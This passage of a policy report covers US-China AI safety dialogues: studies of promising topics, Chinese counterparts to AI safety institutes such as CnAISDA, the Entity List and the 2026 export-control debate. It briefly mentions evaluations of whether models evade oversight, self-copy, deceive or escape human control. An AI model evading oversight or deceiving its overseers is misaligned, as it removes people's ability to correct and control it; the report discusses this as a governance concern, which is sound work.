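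| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as a standard for reporting AI incidents. Their low ratings support Guest and Williams's preference for discussing best practices. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used in a training run. Guest and Williams do not list verification as a topic, so it is a useful addition. It also fits the priority Guest gave verification tools in 2023.

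The two groups differ somewhat on evaluations. Guest and Williams think participants can, with some care, share technical details of tests for whether models can evade oversight. Bucknall and colleagues are more concerned that techniques for bringing out a model's best performance can be useful far beyond the test. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. They see less danger in cooperating on tests for false or biased content. They also consider joint research, in which a rival might plant a hidden flaw in shared software. A rival has fewer such opportunities in an ordinary conversation.

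Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum led another study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, which looked for topics on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024, researchers gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies and company papers. They read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

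They found strong overlap on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting a wide range of people. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, outside audits, and licensing or registration. They recommend that unofficial dialogues discuss registration systems and thresholds for computing power, and that tests of capabilities relevant to national security be left to official talks. The first recommendation is close to the agenda Guest and colleagues suggested in 2023, and the second fits Guest and Williams's reluctance to discuss weapons tests in unofficial dialogues.

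The results are less encouraging for some of Guest and Williams's other topics. They recommend discussing pre-release risk assessments, but the overlap on risk assessments was weak. The researchers also found only some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, though Chinese work on extreme risks has grown since then. Topics where the two sides differ may still be worth discussing, and Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

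The American side of the comparison is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and the analysis relied heavily on a Biden executive order that has since been rescinded.

These studies are not fully independent checks on Guest and Williams's list. Siddiqui contributed ideas to their appendix and was a lead author of both 2025 papers. Guest commented on a draft of one, and a colleague of his at IAPS co-wrote the other.

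Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled a different group for an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, published shortly before the September 2026 summit. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six were people involved in Track 2 dialogues or AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for their value in reducing serious risks and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. Some of the topics came from the study of Chinese and American documents.

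Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic about achieving it. They gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software a better than even chance. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll had only thirteen respondents, drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. But the gap suggests that people who organise unofficial dialogues may overestimate what governments will do with the results.

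The topics with the best combined scores in Kimmel's study included AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger from non-state actors. However, Kimmel did not ask about leaks, and Guest and Williams treat details about weapons capabilities as especially sensitive. The two views are compatible if participants discuss how to keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists without comparing what their own models can do.

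## Rivalry, export controls and the search for a Chinese counterpart

A foreign government that wants to discuss AI safety with China must first decide whom to approach. In late 2023 the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Japan, Singapore and others followed, but China did not. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), Elmgren and Guest therefore looked for government-linked Chinese organisations already doing similar work.

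### The 2024 review

Karson Elmgren and Guest used the American and British institutes as their model, which do technical research (including tests of AI models), help to set standards, and promote cooperation at home and abroad. Elmgren and Guest read English-language studies by specialists in Chinese AI policy, searched in Mandarin on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, and repeated the searches on Chinese government websites. To qualify, an organisation had to perform at least one of the institutes' functions and belong to the government or have close ties to it. If safety was only a small part of its work, it also needed more than one relevant publication or project. These rules excluded most university groups and companies.

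Names were a poor guide, because the Mandarin word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese document about AI *anquan* may concern human control of AI, national security or censorship. Elmgren and Guest therefore described what each organisation had actually done, and picked out five as the most promising:

| Organisation | What it is | Best subject | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
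| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank within the industry ministry | Evaluations | Runs the Fangsheng testing platform and leads an industry alliance |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research lab | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation | Runs the OpenCompass testing platform and has a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
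| Technical Committee 260 (TC260) | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | Published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation | Organises an international forum and joins Track 2 dialogues |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research lab | International cooperation | Holds safety sessions at its annual conference and co-hosted one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety |

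Only some of this work resembles what a Western institute does. BAAI's testing platform checks whether a model could help with cyberattacks, but also whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". In 2024 it had no tests for whether a model could escape human control. TC260 encouraged companies in February 2024 to consider long-term risks such as deception by AI, but the first draft of a more authoritative national standard left those risks out.

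Some important organisations were poor candidates for dialogue. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, has written in detail about losing control of AI, but his lab is also a training ground for cyber operations and has a formal partnership with a Chinese military university. The Cyberspace Administration of China is an undesirable partner because it is the country's main online censor. But it also reviews generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public, so it would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model as unsafe. The experts who are easiest to talk to may therefore have no power to stop a dangerous model.

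Elmgren and Guest relied on open sources, which are better evidence of an organisation's published work than of its influence. They also warned that listing an organisation did not mean blanket approval of cooperation with it.

### Why China had no institute

In November 2024, as the new institutes gathered in San Francisco for the first meeting of their international network, Elmgren and Guest asked why China was missing in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Its absence was not due to a lack of interest, as Andrew Yao, China's most respected computer scientist, had publicly called for a Chinese institute that July.

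The authors suggested three obstacles. Rival organisations wanted the role, and both Beijing and Shanghai had created local institutes that were seeking promotion. China also wanted to lead in AI governance, so copying an Anglo-American invention would look bad. And it might be embarrassed if it founded an institute to join a Western-led group and was then turned away. The article cites no Chinese official for these motives, so they are informed guesses. The public competition between the two cities is the best supported of them.

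Without an institute, foreign partners had to work out for themselves which organisations mattered, and might waste effort on ones with little influence. A single body with an official mandate could also have managed the various Chinese interests and known how to get a decision from senior Communist Party leaders. Elmgren and Guest thought, however, that existing organisations could offer many of the same benefits on narrow subjects.

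One of their examples was a conversation between the American or British institute and CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab about how to measure whether AI helps non-experts make bioweapons. Six months earlier, Guest and Zoe Williams had treated tests of weapons knowledge as too sensitive to share freely with a rival. The two views are compatible if the Western side mostly asks how China tests its models and keeps its own methods private, but the article does not discuss this limit.

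In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed three tiers of membership that would let the network include China without trusting it completely. Core members would be countries with established institutes, and would vote and see all shared resources. Associate members would join working groups and see some resources, but would not vote. Observers, which could include companies, universities and individuals, would contribute to particular projects.

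China could become an associate member, which would allow cooperation on shared interests without committing other members to work with it on subjects such as human rights. Britain had done something similar at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings. If governments did not want the Chinese state in the network, they could admit Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT or individual scientists as observers. The authors thought short projects were a good way to try this, because a failed collaboration would end with the project. They also advised institutes to share methods for testing national security risks only with partners that already exchange intelligence, which would exclude China.

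The plan is practical, but it depends on the core members wanting China involved in some way. In their July 2026 Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander called it unfortunate that the network's founding members did not include China.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China presented CnAISDA, its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains the new body, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

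CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, like the institutes of Canada, France and India. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Four of the five organisations that Elmgren and Guest had recommended are members, counting the Tsinghua institute as part of its university. They had also said that China might form a consortium and that Yao was a natural choice to lead it. Yao is now one of CnAISDA's leading figures, along with Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

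With a network, the government did not have to choose one of the competing organisations. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and has little to do with AI safety. Singer and his co-authors suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. It also does work for the military industry, which could make some foreign partners wary, as with Peng Cheng Lab.

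CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Britain's institute began with about £50 million a year and has had more than 100 full-time staff, whereas Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

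Its link to the government was also unclear. Fu said it had government support, but the authors could not establish which ministry the support came from. By October 2025, when the three wrote *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* for AI Frontiers, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful state planning body, had publicly confirmed the government's backing, but the organization still lacked the staff, budget and Chinese website.

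The authors believe CnAISDA's leaders are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, and they welcome a formal channel outside the United Nations, where China usually prefers to hold such talks. But they think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to have a voice abroad, and that safety comes second to economic growth. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to those companies around the world had made in Seoul. CnAISDA hosted a slightly stronger version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, but DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not take part. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October.

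Singer and his co-authors still find these commitments encouraging. They conclude that safety practices can spread when each country adopts them for its own reasons, and that this may prove more durable than a rigid international framework. This approach is easier to start than the agreement with inspections that Guest studied in 2023, because nobody has to negotiate a treaty, but it gives neither country a way to check what the other is doing.

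CnAISDA was still active in 2026. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), it held a private meeting for more than 70 people during the World AI Conference in July, including members of the American and British delegations. The technical work presented there came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, which fits the earlier description of CnAISDA as a platform for its members.

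Two experts who attended the conference had different impressions. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the industry analyst Paul Triolo describes a maturing system in which Shanghai AI Lab builds the tests while organisations in Beijing define the risks. He thinks foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. But he notes that Shanghai AI Lab develops its own models, so it is not an independent judge of its competitors. He also sees little public evidence that it can demand access to their unreleased systems. Alvin Wang Graylin was less encouraged. His contacts close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as control of information, and the leading developers generally treated it as obeying rules.

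Both impressions can be right, because technical skill can grow faster than official interest in using it. The 2024 advice that a foreign institute choose its partner by subject still holds. CnAISDA can make introductions, but a detailed discussion of testing will involve its members. CnAISDA is also not necessarily the counterpart for official talks, since China's Commerce Ministry described the September 2026 meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

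### Obstacles in Washington

In their ChinaTalk article, Elmgren and Guest wrote that Washington had a "frosty attitude" to engagement with China, which might get frostier under Donald Trump. They added that the perception of an "AI race" could make safety dialogues especially difficult. Their brief comment on the Geneva talks was that public evidence did not show which government had asked for the meeting, so it was "anyone's guess" whether the dialogue would survive the change of president. The dialogue lapsed until 2026.

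Guest and Williams noted in a footnote that American policymakers sometimes complain about having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. A sceptic could therefore accept that the recommended topics are safe to discuss and still oppose the dialogue.

The new administration gave Chinese organisations less reason to expect an American partner. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the founding director of the American institute had already resigned. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions. Singer and his co-authors thought other countries might be easier partners for CnAISDA. Singapore had already worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

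The United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, which left Americans less free to work with it. American organisations may not trade with or transfer technology to a listed organisation, and the usual justification for a listing is a link to foreign military activity. BAAI was a founding member of CnAISDA and one of the five counterparts that Elmgren and Guest had recommended five months before the listing.

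The list does not ban non-commercial contact. But in AI Frontiers, Guest and his co-authors point out that the boundaries are unclear on a technical subject like AI, and predict that a listing is "sure to have a chilling effect". They do not cite a cancelled meeting or project. Still, the prediction is reasonable, because an American researcher who explains a testing method to BAAI might worry that this counts as transferring technology, and cautious employers may tell their staff to avoid such contact.

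The listings also matter to Chinese companies. Graylin reports that removal from American restriction lists was the most common request he heard in Shanghai, ahead of any request about tariffs. He suggests removing a few non-sensitive companies on a trial basis, with conditions.

### What Guest has written about export controls

Guest's published remarks on export controls are brief and neither support nor oppose the controls on China. The fullest are in the May 2024 brief on dialogue topics. Its section on non-proliferation covers keeping dangerous AI from third countries and leaves out measures that the United States and China direct at each other. The main example it gives is the American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Guest and Williams write that they are "unsure whether it would be productive" to put these controls on a Track 2 agenda.

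IAPS also publishes work on enforcing export controls, but that is not evidence of Guest's own view. His later comments on the Entity List concern its effect on scientific contact, not whether the United States should restrict China's access to technology.

In an appendix, Guest and Williams consider whether China would help to keep dangerous AI from spreading, and find mixed evidence. China had expressed concern about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, and it belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits nuclear exports. Its membership shows that rivals can jointly restrict a technology in which they compete, although Washington accuses China of breaking some of its nuclear promises. But in its Global AI Governance Initiative, China declares that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It had also repeatedly criticised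 the American-led chip controls. Guest and Williams called this criticism "hardly surprising" because China was the controls' main target.

The signs are still mixed. CnAISDA's founding document calls for the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models, which is close to the cooperation Guest and Williams had in mind. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that China was considering export restrictions on its own most advanced models, though its motive could be commercial advantage as easily as safety. The same month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-backed organisation in Shanghai that aims to spread AI skills and infrastructure to developing countries. China may be willing to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists while opposing any rule that keeps ordinary AI from other governments.

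### The 2026 dispute over controls and dialogue

The question Guest and Williams had set aside became urgent when Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to discuss AI in May 2026. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by "maximum pressure" through export controls.

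McGuire believes that China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using AI, according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026). He therefore expects them to treat talks as a chance to win concessions on chips, as he thinks they did in 2024. In his view, a larger American lead would let the United States choose the safety rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. He sees one shared interest, since a biological weapon that terrorists made with AI would threaten both countries.

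The AI company Anthropic also favours tighter controls, as the online magazine Domino Theory explained in a survey of the dispute. The company argues that if Chinese AI models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. The formal models of technology races that Guest and Williams cited give this argument some support, because close rivals in those models cut back on safety to stay ahead. But Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

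Triolo thinks this approach would damage the talks. He objects to tighter restrictions and to the language that comes with them. He argues that if Washington publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes, Chinese experts will be less willing to cooperate on technical safety. Graylin's conversations in Shanghai offer some evidence for this. The main complaint he heard was about controls and listings, and several people told him that a chip shortage leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests. These people have an obvious interest in getting more chips, and there is no guarantee that they would use them for testing.

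Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would go further and consider relaxing the controls in return for a safety pact. He calls them "an act of aggression" and says they failed to stop China from building powerful AI. Singer, Guest's co-author on CnAISDA, rejects trading chips for safety and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He would start with how to test models for extreme risks, because he believes both countries now have their own reasons to manage those risks. If he is right, the United States does not need to offer concessions to get China to take part.

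MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks altogether. They propose a dialogue in which neither side bargains. They think American negotiators should not offer better chips in return for limits on China's open-source models, or use the talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is the purpose of the controls.

McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue, so he and the Brookings authors disagree less about its agenda than about policy outside the talks. He thinks the United States can tighten controls without ruling out cooperation on safety, while Triolo expects the damage from tighter controls to extend to that cooperation. Official talks went ahead in September 2026 with the main controls still in place, which suggests that controls alone do not prevent dialogue. But this does not settle the matter, because the United States had not applied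 maximum pressure. In January it had approved limited sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. On the eve of the September talks, however, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips were still not reaching China.

The two governments have also made it harder to separate AI safety from export controls by placing the AI talks inside a trade negotiation. Participants in an unofficial dialogue have more freedom because they cannot lift controls and so have nothing to bargain with. They could use a session to explain how each side sees the controls. But that argument might dominate the meeting, as it partly did in Geneva, and leave less time for the safety topics on which participants could make progress.
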